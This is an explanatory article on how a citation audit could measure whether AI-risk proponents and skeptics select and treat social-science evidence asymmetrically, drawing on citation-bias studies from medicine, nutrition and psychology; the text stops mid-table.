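# How to audit the way AI-risk proponents and skeptics cite social science

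## What a citation audit of the AI-risk debate would measure

A citation audit uses fixed rules to code what a set of documents cites and how the documents treat those sources. In the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, both sides cite results from economics, psychology and game theory. An audit of that debate would record which results each side cites, what limits it attaches to them, and whether it raises objections to unfavorable results that it doesn't raise to favorable ones.

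In an invented case, an author who thinks the danger is exaggerated writes an essay arguing that people can supervise AI systems. One experiment is evidence against this: volunteers who worked with a computer adviser kept following its advice after it had begun to make obvious mistakes. The author dismisses the experiment because the volunteers were undergraduates earning course credit, and says trained operators would behave differently. Two pages later, the author cites a second experiment, in which volunteers stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, as evidence that people stay wary of machines. The author doesn't mention that these volunteers were also undergraduates.

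The remark about students is fair, but the author made it only where it helped. Someone on the other side could write the opposite essay from the same two experiments, trusting the first and dismissing the second. One essay proves little, though, because the author may know of a follow-up with professional pilots that supports the second experiment and may have left it out for lack of space. An auditor would need to count cases across many essays and studies to tell whether this is a habit or an accident.

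### Camps and imported studies

A camp is a group of authors who share a position on how serious AI risk is. The two main camps are proponents, who hold that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, and skeptics, who doubt it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, uses "AI risk skepticism" to mean either doubt about scenarios in which artificial general intelligence does great harm or the belief that such risks are unfounded.

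Field surveyed 111 AI experts (about a tenth of those he emailed) and found two clusters of correlated beliefs, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and one that treats it as an uncontrollable agent. But the experts themselves divide less neatly. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

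If an audit sorts people by a numerical forecast, the result depends heavily on the question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on eleven "concerned" participants and eleven "skeptics". Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. After eight weeks of discussion, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%. For a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the two groups gave 40% and 30%. The groups are clearly divided on the first question but barely on the second, so an auditor has to specify which outcome, and by what date, a proponent expects and a skeptic doubts.

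In the same project, the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well but hardly changed their views, which suggests why an audit would be useful. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament, in which four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, materially persuaded neither specialists nor superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that its concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader commenting on the institute's post argued that this is a difference in worldview only if the group reasons that way about most questions, and that doing so for AI alone risks special pleading. A citation audit applies the same test to the use of evidence, by checking whether an author holds results that favour the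 other side to the same standard.

An imported study is a result from economics, psychology or game theory that an author uses as a premise in an argument about AI risk. For example, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, point to two works, one by Eliezer Yudkowsky and one by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, that draw on the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event likelier when examples of it come easily to mind. Catastrophes without precedent have no examples to recall, so people may underestimate how likely they are.

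A result is welcome if it supports the position of the camp that cites it and unwelcome if it counts against that position. The same study can be either, depending on the argument, as the availability heuristic shows. The same two works acknowledge that end-of-the-world fiction can sway people where facts are lacking. A skeptic could use this to argue that films have made machine takeovers easy to picture, so people may overestimate the risk. Most imported studies probably favor one camp. For the rest, a coder has to look at the argument in which the study appears.

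### Selection and treatment

The author in the invented essay cited both experiments but handled them differently. Another author might cite only the convenient one. An audit estimates these two faults separately.

Selection asymmetry means that a camp cites welcome results more often than unwelcome ones of equal relevance and quality. Treatment asymmetry means that a camp raises more objections to the unwelcome results it cites than to the welcome ones of equal quality. Suppose an auditor has listed 100 equally sound and relevant imported studies, of which 50 are welcome to a given group of authors and 50 are unwelcome. The numbers in this example are invented.

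| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome studies cited | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Unwelcome studies cited | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| **Odds ratio for selection** | **16** | **1** |
| Welcome studies that draw an objection | 8 of 40 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Unwelcome studies that draw an objection | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| **Odds ratio for treatment** | **1** | **6** |

Group A omits most of the evidence against its position but treats the evidence it does cite even-handedly. Nobody who read only its essays would notice a problem, because the essays don't mention the 40 missing studies. Group B cites favorable and unfavorable evidence at the same rate but then attacks the unfavorable evidence.

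The odds ratio expresses each asymmetry as a single number. Odds are the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it didn't. Group B objected to 18 of the 30 unwelcome studies it cited and did not object to the other 12, so the odds are 18/12, or 1.5. For the welcome studies, the odds are 6/24, or 0.25. Dividing 1.5 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of 6. A ratio of 1 would mean that Group B objected to welcome and unwelcome studies at the same rate.

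The odds ratio of 6 corresponds to a threefold rise in the share of studies that drew an objection, from 20% to 60%, not a sixfold one. Statisticians still use the odds ratio because a ratio of shares changes with the event one chooses to count. From welcome to unwelcome studies, the share with an objection triples, while the share without one halves, from 80% to 40%. The odds ratio is 6 if one counts objections and 1/6 if one counts their absence, and both values represent the same strength of association.

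The two asymmetries can also distort each other. A third group might cite an unwelcome study only when it has a rebuttal ready, so that it cites 10 of the 50 and objects to 9. Its treatment figure would be very high, largely because it left out the 40 studies it could not answer. A group that cited no unwelcome studies would have no treatment figure, so an audit of treatment alone would miss it. Group A's treatment figure of 1 rests on only ten studies, and one more objection would raise it to about 1.7. An auditor therefore needs to measure both asymmetries and interpret the treatment figure in light of how many unwelcome studies the group cited.

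The table also leaves out differences in study quality, which are the hardest part to handle. If the studies that undercut an author's position happen to be worse, the author should object to them more. An audit therefore needs an outside rating of how sound each study is, made without regard to which side the study helps.

### Two kinds of objection

A caveat is any stated limit on a cited result, whether or not the author means to discredit it. "The participants were students" can inform the reader or discredit the result, depending on what follows. Two kinds of discrediting caveat matter most here.

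A replication objection is the claim that a result has failed, or would fail, to replicate. To replicate an experiment is to run it again with new participants, following the original procedure as closely as possible, to see whether the result recurs. It may not recur if a small sample produced a striking difference by chance, or if the first team tried several analyses and published the one that worked. A failed replication doesn't settle whether the original result was right, since the second team may have been unlucky or changed something that mattered. A coder can check the claim that a replication *has* failed against the published record, but the claim that one *would* fail is a prediction.

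An external-validity objection is the claim that a result does not carry over from the people or setting studied to the case at hand. Critics who complain that the subjects were undergraduates are making this objection. They accept that the students behaved as reported but deny that trained operators would do the same. This is a separate question from whether the result replicates. A finding can replicate in twenty student laboratories and still be a poor guide to behavior in a control room, and a finding about real operators can fail to replicate with another crew.

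In arguments about AI, an author can reasonably question the external validity of practically any study imported from social science. No experiment can yet enrol people who supervise a machine more capable than any now built, and studies of how past machines changed work examined different machines. The clearest example is game theory, where a theorem cannot fail to replicate because anyone who works through the proof correctly gets the same answer, but one can still ask whether the players in the model resemble real companies or governments. Since the objection is always available, its presence in an essay tells a reader little, but an audit can measure when the author chooses to raise it.

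### The nearest existing studies

No one appears to have published a citation audit that compares proponents and skeptics of AI risk, though such audits exist for the dispute over dietary salt and for US policy documents.

The closest work on the two camps examines their arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025) takes the cases that leading proponents and critics of AI made on Lex Fridman's podcast and breaks them into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. It finds that the disagreements are mainly causal and predictive rather than moral. This is encouraging for an auditor because results from economics or psychology can help test causal premises. But the study compares the premises without assessing whether they are sound.

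Two studies have measured the divide between AI safety, which works on keeping highly capable systems under control, and AI ethics, which works on harms such as discrimination. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to code the titles and abstracts of 69,290 conference papers and found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. This finding concerns the evidence researchers produce, and abstracts seldom show how they handle other people's evidence. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers and found that 83% of collaborations stay within one field. They chose co-authorship over citations partly because citations are a noisy signal of how one group of researchers receives another's work. An audit therefore has to code the citing passage, the sentences in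 which a writer refers to a study and says something about it, rather than just count citations. The divide between safety and ethics also differs from the one between proponents and skeptics. Timnit Gebru, whose work belongs to AI ethics, is a prominent critic of the preoccupation with existential risk, but she does not think AI is harmless.

The review by Jehn and colleagues comes closest to such an audit in its material, because it uses reference lists. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They grouped these by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite many of the same works. Each shared reference strengthens the link between two documents, but its contribution is divided by the number of times the whole collection cites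 it, so widely cited works count for little. This produced ten clusters, one of them on AI. Roughly half the documents shared too few references with the rest to join the network.

This shows how the field has grown (from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023) and which literatures its authors draw on, but not what they think of those literatures. Suppose the skeptic of the invented essay and a proponent both cite the two student experiments, each trusting the one the other rejects. Bibliographic coupling would count them as close neighbours because they share references. Something like this happens in the AI cluster, where most documents examine the dangers but several, including a paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, criticise the arguments for existential risk. If someone labelled each document's camp by hand and listed the studies it could have cited, the reference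 lists would support a rough first estimate of selection asymmetry, but they contain no information about treatment.

The review also misses much of the debate. Jehn and colleagues note that the catalogue omits newspaper articles, blogs and posts on the AI Alignment Forum, where much technical work on AI risk appears. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of 383 peer-reviewed papers, also leaves out the forum and the related site LessWrong. The gap may be worse on the skeptics' side. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the case against existential risk gets extensive coverage in the media and in opinion pieces, but hardly any scholarly publications develop it rigorously. An audit confined to journals would therefore have few skeptical papers to compare with the proponents' papers.

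### What the counts leave open

Even a large asymmetry would not reveal anyone's motives, because authors can omit a study simply because they have never come across it. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AIs will mostly pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival, whatever their final goals. Respondents who worried least about catastrophe were the least familiar with such ideas, and the most concerned knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Nobody has run the same check for social science findings, but similar gaps in knowledge would produce selection asymmetry without any intent to mislead.

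Authors sometimes borrow references from people they trust, so forty citations of one study may reflect a single person's judgment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an ethnography in which Ahmed and colleagues noted that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It is sometimes reasonable to scrutinize an unwelcome result more closely than a welcome one, for instance when it contradicts a large body of sound work.

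An audit also can't settle which camp is right about AI, because how selectively authors quote doesn't determine whether their conclusion is true. A high odds ratio does reduce how much a reader can infer from the citations. If a camp objects to student samples only when the result is unwelcome, the lack of an objection is no evidence that a sample was good.

The auditor first samples documents from both camps and assigns each author to a camp, then lists the social science studies they cite and decides which camp each study helps. Coders then read the citing passages and record caveats and objections. Where possible, the auditor blinds the coders by hiding facts that could sway their judgment, such as the author's camp. Finally, the auditor estimates the two asymmetries and tests whether innocent explanations account for them.

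## Audits of which studies each side cites

To look for selection asymmetry, an auditor can sort documents by conclusion and check whether they mostly cite others that agree with them. Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016), in *Why do we think we know what we know?*, did this for dietary salt. The World Health Organization advises adults to eat less than 2 grams of sodium a day because high intakes raise blood pressure, which increases the risk of heart disease and stroke. Opponents argue that very low intakes also do harm, which may cancel the benefit.

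Trinquart and colleagues collected 269 reports, published between 1978 and 2014, on whether salt intake affects cardiovascular disease or death. Only 68 presented primary studies. Another 176 were comments, letters or narrative reviews, so most of the material was argument, as it would be in an audit of AI-risk essays. The conclusions of 146 reports supported cutting salt across the population, 88 contradicted the case for it and 35 were inconclusive. The team then recorded which reports cited each other, counting repeated citations once, and found 2,156 links.

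More than half the reports favor salt reduction, so two supportive reports would often be linked by chance, and the raw share of links between like-minded reports would not be very informative. The team therefore fitted an exponential random graph model, which treats the observed network as one of many that could have formed among the same reports and estimates which features of a pair make a link more likely. The results can be interpreted like those of a logistic regression. Among pairs with the same gap in publication year, the same gap in journal impact factor (a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited) and the same type of cited report, the odds of a citation are 1.51 times as high when the two reports agree about salt as when they disagree (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 1.65).

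Trinquart and colleagues describe the odds ratio of 1.51 as 1.51 times "more likely" to cite. This wording is imprecise but makes little difference here, because only 6% of the about 36,000 pairs formed by the 269 reports have a link. When an event is that rare, the odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities are nearly equal.

The figure of 1.51 also pools the three groups, so it could mean that both sides moderately favored their own side's reports, or that one side did so strongly and the other hardly at all. An AI-risk audit needs a separate figure for each camp to show which is more selective. Trinquart and colleagues acknowledge that some of the salt pattern may come from people citing themselves and their co-authors, and their model has no term for this. Self-citation should matter less for AI risk, because an essayist who cites an experiment on trust in machines usually had no part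 in running it.

Even systematic reviews, which use a stated procedure to find and weigh all the eligible studies on a question, had little overlap in the studies they included. Ten such reviews drew on 48 primary studies. When one review included a study, the chance that another also included it was 27%, or 15% for randomized trials. Supportive reviews were more likely than other reviews to include supportive studies (43.7% against 23.0%), and contradictory reviews were more likely to include contradictory ones (41.5% against 14.4%).

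These last figures don't show that reviewers picked studies to suit a conclusion, because a review whose criteria happened to admit more supportive studies would also end up supportive. The studies also covered different populations, from the general public to patients with heart failure, so reviews that asked different questions had reason to choose different studies. Trinquart and colleagues argue that the disagreement goes beyond selection criteria, but they don't compare reviews that used the same criteria. An AI-risk auditor who lists the "relevant" studies can still expect competent colleagues to produce a different list.

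### Who classed the salt reports

Two of the three authors, Trinquart and Galea, classified the reports independently. They relied mainly on the conclusion in the abstract and turned to the full text when the abstract was missing or unclear. This saves a lot of reading, but an abstract's conclusion can be firmer than the paper supports. If the resulting errors are unrelated to who cites a report, they mix the groups and pull the odds ratio toward 1, so the true figure would be higher than 1.51.

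Coding errors that are related to who cites a report are more dangerous. A coder who knows the field may recognize an unclear report's authors, or remember which side tends to cite them, and assign the report to that side. This would create the pattern that the study set out to measure. Galea had already co-written articles on the salt controversy, and the paper mentions no blinding and gives no rate of agreement between the two coders. The risk would be greater with AI-risk essays. They often have no abstract, so coders would have to read the essays themselves, and the coders who know the debate best would recognize the most authors.

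### Could the evidence explain the pattern?

The journal published invited commentaries with the salt study. In one of them, *The salt wars described but not explained*, Neal (2016) has little doubt that the citing pattern is real, but he objects that nobody assessed the quality of the research that the reports cite. He thinks the evidence, though imperfect, clearly favors salt reduction, and that a polarized debate does not necessarily mean the science is uncertain. Neal declares that he chairs the Australian division of World Action on Salt and Health, but his argument still deserves an answer.

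If he is right that authors on every side cite supportive reports more often because those reports are better, opponents would cite them too, and most of the like-minded pattern would disappear. Some would remain because most reports are supportive, so their authors would appear to favor allies even if they were only choosing better evidence. But a rough calculation from the sizes of the three groups suggests that everyone would have to favor supportive reports about tenfold to produce an odds ratio of 1.51. In fact, the three groups received similar numbers of citations.

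Neal's argument therefore does not refute the finding, but without quality ratings nobody can tell which side is to blame. AI-risk proponents and skeptics would both give the same reply to an audit that published only citation counts.

Ioannidis (2016), in *Salt and the assault of opinion on evidence*, accepts the polarization and reports that it reappeared when the journal invited comments. One scientist declined to comment, calling the paper rubbish because it ignored the industry funding that he believed was behind most papers against salt reduction. Martin O'Donnell and colleagues, who consider the evidence for reducing intake from moderate to low inconclusive, suggested excluding anyone who had ever expressed an opinion on salt from writing guidelines.

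Ioannidis himself is concerned with what happens before anyone cites a study, when researchers, reviewers and editors influence which studies are done, how their results are reported and which are published. This influence doesn't change the odds of citation among published reports, so it doesn't affect the figure of 1.51, but it does limit what an auditor can mean by "the available evidence." If journals had rejected experiments in which people supervised machines well, an author could cite the published studies even-handedly and still give a lopsided picture.

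### How much overlap to expect

The salt reports cite one another, whereas writers on AI risk cite studies by psychologists and economists who were mostly writing about something else. American policy documents are a closer comparison in this respect. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. Only 5 to 6% of the scientific papers cited in these documents were cited by both the Democratic or left-leaning side and the Republican or right-leaning side.

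The share of papers cited by both sides could never have been near 100%, because a paper with only one citation can't be shared. The two sides also cite science at different rates, and if one side cites little, there can't be much overlap. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite any science as those from Republican-controlled ones, and those from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones.

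A permutation baseline estimates how much overlap to expect if politics played no part in the choice of papers. The analyst shuffles the party labels among the citations, keeping fixed the number of citations each paper receives and the number each side makes. The analyst then counts the papers cited by both sides and averages that count over many shuffles.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of AI-risk essays cites 100 studies: 70 of them once, 20 twice and 10 five times. Of those 160 citations, proponents made 96 and skeptics 64. If an auditor shuffles the camp labels among the citations, the 70 studies with one citation still can't be shared by both camps. A study with two citations has about a 48% chance of being shared, which gives nearly 10 shared studies. A study with five has about a 92% chance, which gives about 9 more. Roughly 19 of the 100 studies would therefore be shared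 if camp made no difference, and an auditor who found 9 should compare that with 19. If some authors cite the same study in many essays, it is better to shuffle the labels among authors, so that one author's repeated citations don't count as separate choices.

Furnas and colleagues put the expected share of papers cited by both sides at 12 to 13%, more than double what they observed. In a stricter test, they kept only papers with at least two policy citations. Furnas and Wang (2026) studied the same kinds of documents in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* and found that 6.70% of papers were cited by both sides, against an expected 14.08%.

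| Source and documents | Observed share | Expected share | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnas and colleagues, Congress, papers cited at least twice | 31.1% | 58.7% | 0.53 |
| Furnas and colleagues, think tanks, papers cited at least twice | 20.5% | 50.6% | 0.41 |
| Furnas and Wang, Congress | 14.88% | 20.82% | 0.71 |
| Furnas and Wang, think tanks | 7.43% | 15.60% | 0.48 |
| Furnas and Wang, both combined | 6.70% | 14.08% | 0.48 |

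The observed share runs from under 7% to 31%, depending on which papers and documents count, so an overlap figure without a baseline means little. The ratio in the last column varies less, but it does differ by subject. Furnas and Wang found about 50% of the expected overlap in economics but only 20 to 25% in computer science. An AI-risk audit should therefore report economics, psychology and game theory separately if it has enough citations.

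Papers that both sides cite receive 63 times as many scientific citations as the average paper in their field, compared with about 35 times for papers that only one side cites. They also tend to be older. If the AI debate is similar, the studies that both camps cite will mostly be famous ones. They would make it easy to compare how the camps treat the same result, but they would be a poor sample of all the social science the camps cite.

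### Matching on topic

Two groups may also cite different papers because they write about different topics. To check this, Furnas and colleagues used software that represents words as lists of numbers to find pairs of documents with nearly identical titles. The overlap between Democratic and Republican documents was still well below the baseline, by a similar margin to before. In one pair on the minimum wage, the left-of-center Urban Institute and the right-of-center Employment Policies Institute cited 62 papers in all, only one of which appeared in both documents. The Urban Institute cited several papers on who gains and loses from a minimum wage, while the Employment Policies Institute cited work almost exclusively on jobs and labor supply.

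One paper out of 62 is a striking figure, but any two documents on a broad topic may have few references in common. Furnas and colleagues provide better evidence by also pairing documents from the same side. They found that these pairs cited more similar science than pairs from opposite sides did. An AI-risk auditor could do the same by comparing a proponent's essay on whether people can oversee AI with a skeptic's essay on that question, and then with another proponent's.

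However, neither policy study codes what the cited papers found. The Employment Policies Institute may have left out papers on distribution because they were unwelcome, or because its readers wanted to know about jobs. Low overlap is therefore consistent with selection asymmetry but doesn't measure it.

### One claim and its sources

The neurologist Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed a single medical claim through the literature. Many papers state that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce and are damaged by beta-amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg found 242 papers that discuss the claim and traced 675 citations among them. A second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data on the claim. Greenberg describes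 three distortions.

Citation bias is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Greenberg compared four papers whose data supported a claim with six whose data weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. One laboratory had written all four, but it had also written two of the neglected six, so citing authors weren't simply avoiding a rival group. Better methods don't seem to explain the gap either, because Greenberg judged that the four had major technical weaknesses, including not reporting how many muscle fibres were affected.

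Amplification occurs when a claim gains support through citations to papers that contain no data on it. Greenberg followed references from paper to paper and counted more than 220,000 chains of supportive citations, 95% of which passed through four review articles by one research group.

Invention is the use of citations to create apparent facts. An author may cite a paper that offers a hypothesis as if it had established it, or cite a paper that doesn't address the point at all. Greenberg also counts citation diversion, which is citing a paper but changing its meaning, as invention. For example, one paper found neither beta-amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and found them in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim.

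Authors ignored the unwelcome data, and no paper in the network refuted or criticized it, so an audit that looked only for objections would have found nothing wrong. Many authors may not have known about the data, since no review article mentioned it.

The same method would work for auditing one claim borrowed from social science, such as the claim that people defer too much to automated advice. The auditor would trace each citation back to see whether it leads to an experiment, a popular book or someone else's essay. This takes a lot of reading. Greenberg searched 766 papers for statements about one claim.

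### A preference for positive results

Authors may cite selectively without taking sides. In *Scientific citations favor positive results*, Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017) reviewed 52 studies of citation bias. Their pooled results showed that articles with statistically significant results receive 1.6 times as many citations as articles without them. Articles whose authors conclude that their hypothesis was supported receive 2.7 times as many as others.

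This preference can look like partisanship. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 experiments find that people trust machines too much and 50 equally good ones find no such effect. Proponents welcome the first set and skeptics the second, but everyone prefers to cite positive results, so each camp cites 30 of the first set and 20 of the second. The odds ratio for selecting welcome studies is 2.25 for proponents and 0.44 for skeptics. Proponents appear biased and skeptics appear generous to the other side, even though both camps cited the same number of each kind. An auditor who examined only one camp would mistake its preference for positive results for a preference for one side.

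Only one of the two habits showed up clearly in the literature on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. *Selective citation in scientific literature* (Urlings, Duyx and colleagues, 2019) examined 169 publications on whether the chemical harms human health. Positive studies were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as negative ones, but authors were hardly more likely to cite a study whose outcome matched their own (odds ratio 1.06, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.42). The interval doesn't rule out a modest effect, but controversy evidently doesn't always produce the pattern seen in the salt literature.

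Urlings and colleagues took two precautions that an AI-risk audit could copy. They counted a citation as possible only if the earlier publication was already online when the later one was submitted, which left 12,432 possible citations, of which 808 had occurred. They also did not search reference lists for more publications, because that would add only work that had been cited and miss work that nobody had cited. Trinquart and colleagues did search reference lists. An auditor who compiled the social science studies from the AI-risk essays themselves would also miss the studies that none of those essays cite.

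Gøtzsche (2021), in *Citation bias*, criticizes Duyx and colleagues for claiming to cover all the available evidence when they had missed two of his own papers. The complaint about the search is fair, but it gives little reason to think the pooled result is wrong. His warning about statistical adjustment is more useful to an auditor. Jannot and colleagues found that significant results received twice as many citations, but the difference vanished once they adjusted for the journal's impact factor. If leading journals prefer significant results and authors prefer to cite leading journals, the bias operates partly through the journal, and adjusting for impact factor hides it. Adjusting for a study's fame could hide bias in the AI debate in the same way, if the study became famous because one camp kept citing it.

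A preference for recent studies can also look like bias. Gøtzsche describes an audit by Hutchison and colleagues in which reviews of pneumococcal vaccines cited unsupportive trials about twice as often as supportive ones. All seven trials in adults from before 1980 were supportive, while six of the seven later ones were not, so the reviewers may have preferred recent work. Replications are newer than the experiments they repeat, so an author who cites the latest research could likewise seem biased against the original finding.

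Gøtzsche's 1987 audit of drug trials offers a way to audit documents one at a time. For each report comparing two anti-inflammatory drugs, he treated all trials of the same two drugs published more than two years earlier as the evidence available to its authors. He then checked whether results favoring the new drug made up a larger share of the report's references than of that evidence. The share was larger in 44 reports, smaller in 22 and the same in 10. Each report counts once, so a few long reference lists can't dominate the result. That would help with AI-risk documents, which range from short blog posts to books.

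### When both sides cite the same study

*Reviewing the climate change reviewers*, by Ferenc Jankó and colleagues (2014), compared the reference lists of two opposed reports on climate change. One was the physical-science volume of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fourth assessment, and the other was *Climate Change Reconsidered*, a counter-report from the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank. According to the abstract and excerpts that Curry (2014) published on her blog, the reports shared only 262 references, or 4.4% of the total. Both drew mainly on the same journals, but the Heartland report relied more on journals about the climate of the distant past.

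These excerpts give no baseline for the 4.4%. The salt reviews, which often left out each other's studies, suggest that two reports with the same outlook might not cite many of the same studies either. Jankó and colleagues learned more by reading how the reports used their references, particularly in the passages on extreme weather and past climates. The two reports could use the same article quite differently. Each side also had favorite authors, and when it compared their findings with the other side's, it predictably favored its own.

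Furnas and Wang warn that the same may be true of their own results, since each party may interpret a shared paper differently or use it for a different purpose. Trinquart and colleagues didn't record whether a report endorsed or attacked what it cited, so a letter written to refute a supportive trial counts the same in their network as one that relies on it.

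## Audits of how authors treat results that contradict them

Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, coded what authors wrote about three medical claims that looked well supported until randomized trials contradicted them.

### Vitamin E, beta-carotene and estrogen

In 1993, two observational studies reported that people who took vitamin E supplements had roughly a 40% lower risk of heart attacks and other cardiovascular events than people who took none. The participants chose whether to take the vitamin, so those who took it may have been healthier to begin with. The HOPE trial avoided this problem by assigning the vitamin at random. In 2000 it reported a relative risk of 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.16), which rules out a benefit anywhere near 40%.

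Tatsioni and colleagues sampled articles from 1997, 2001 and 2005 that cited either of the 1993 studies. They dropped seven that cited the studies wrongly or for an unrelated purpose, which left 165. From each article they copied every sentence that referred to the studies, along with any neighboring sentences that continued the argument. They then classed the whole article as favorable if its author argued that vitamin E helps, unfavorable if its author argued that the vitamin is useless or harmful, and equivocal only if its author presented both views without taking a side.

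Two investigators classified the articles independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had a weighted kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. This statistic corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Their agreement was very high, but the task was fairly easy, because most authors make it plain whether they think a vitamin works. Coders will probably agree less often on whether a remark about student participants is meant to inform or to discredit.

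Among articles that cited the original studies, the share favorable to the claim fell from 77% in 1997 to 57% in 2001 and 50% in 2005, five years after HOPE, while the unfavorable share rose from 2% to 34%. For the other two claims, the team examined articles from 2006. Of the 16 that cited a well-known 1981 review proposing that beta-carotene prevents cancer, 10 were favorable (62.5%), about a decade after trials had contradicted the claim. Of the 47 that cited a 1996 study suggesting that estrogen protects against Alzheimer's disease, 29 were favorable (61.7%), two years after the main contradicting trial. With only 16 articles on beta-carotene, the true favorable share for that claim could be anywhere from about 35% to 85%.

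These percentages also depend on how the articles are sampled. Tatsioni and colleagues expected people who still cite a contradicted study to be more likely than others to believe it, so they drew a second sample of 29 articles from 2005 that cited HOPE. Only 6 of those (21%) were favorable to vitamin E. An AI-risk auditor can keep the choice of study from determining the result by choosing documents from each camp before looking at what they cite.

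Most of the later articles that still favored vitamin E did not cite HOPE, the trial that contradicted them. Of the 44 later articles that cited HOPE, 10 were favorable, compared with 50 of the 68 that did not cite it. The study's text puts the number citing HOPE at 72, but the breakdown by stance and the odds ratios fit only 44, so the authors seem to have swapped the two groups. None of the ten favorable beta-carotene articles cited the leading contradicting trial, and nine cited no contradicting trial. However, 15 of the 29 favorable estrogen articles cited the main contradicting trial.

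Authors may dispute contrary results when they are new and stop mentioning them later. Two medical claims are too few to establish this, but an auditor should still record when contrary evidence first appeared for each social science study that a camp cites. Otherwise, a camp facing recent contrary results could seem more combative than one facing older results, even if both behave the same way.

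### The counterarguments

Tatsioni and colleagues also listed the arguments that authors used to defend vitamin E and estrogen against the trials. A few were claims of bias, for instance that a meta-analysis had ignored favorable observational studies. Most were objections to external validity, which the team sorted by whether they concerned the participants, the treatment, other treatments given alongside it, or the outcome.

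Defenders of vitamin E argued that it might work only early in artery disease, and that many trial patients already had advanced disease. They also pointed out that some trials used a synthetic form, that the body absorbs the vitamin better with fatty meals, and that a benefit might take more than five years to appear. Defenders of estrogen noted that the women in the main trial were 68 on average and that the hormones came from horses.

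Some of these objections may be right. For example, a trial in women of 68 could easily miss an effect that depends on starting treatment at menopause. Tatsioni and colleagues concede that many of the objections may be valid, but add that such a wide range is what one would expect if people were defending a belief at all costs. This inference is weak, because any claim with enough defenders will attract many defenses, some good and some bad. The team also didn't count how often each argument appeared, so an auditor can use the list to draft categories but not to tell which objections are common.

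### Psychology after failed replications

Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, applied a similar method to four findings in psychology:

- ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use
- facial feedback, the idea that a person's expression influences how they feel
- money priming, in which a reminder of money makes people favor free markets
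- flag priming, in which the sight of an American flag moves people toward the Republican Party

Hardwicke and colleagues followed citations to five original studies whose findings other researchers had tried to replicate. Each replication involved between 17 and 36 laboratories, used a sample 23 to 211 times as large as the original, and found an effect close to zero. Two of the five studies were on ego depletion, because that replication targeted a classic experiment from 1998 but used a computer task from a 2014 experiment.

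They registered their plan in advance and coded 604 articles from the year before each replication and the years after it. They skipped the year of the replication because authors whose papers were already in press could hardly have cited it. One of six coders copied the relevant passages from each article and labeled it favorable, equivocal, unfavorable or unclassifiable. Unclassifiable articles were those that took no position on the effect, such as those that only borrowed a procedure.

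A second coder then checked the passages and the classification, and the two made changes in 31 cases (5%) after discussion. This figure doesn't measure agreement between independent coders, because the second coder could see the first coder's answers and may have let borderline cases stand. The kappa that Tatsioni and colleagues reported is therefore better evidence that two people can apply such categories consistently.

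The replications had little effect on how authors cited the original studies. The favorable share of citations fell from 88% to 78% for the facial-feedback study and from 79% to 77% for the classic ego-depletion study. Many authors did not mention the replications. Only 20% of the articles that cited the classic ego-depletion study in 2017 also cited its replication, and only 18% in 2019. For facial feedback, the share rose from 13% to 41%. For money and flag priming, it never exceeded half. The exception was the 2014 ego-depletion study. More than 88% of the articles citing it also cited its replication, perhaps because the replicators had used that study's own task.

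A larger study, *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, had a similar result. It examined 95 replications from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology and found little evidence that citations to the original studies adjusted afterwards. But it is a weaker test of how authors respond to results that contradict them. Hardwicke and colleagues note that the project's report didn't cite the original studies, so many authors may not have heard about the replications, and that researchers dispute how far the project contradicted the originals.

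In 127 cases, an author cited both an original study and its replication. The table separates those who still cited the original favorably from the rest.

| Stance toward the original study | Defended it against the replication | Offered no defense |
|---|---|---|
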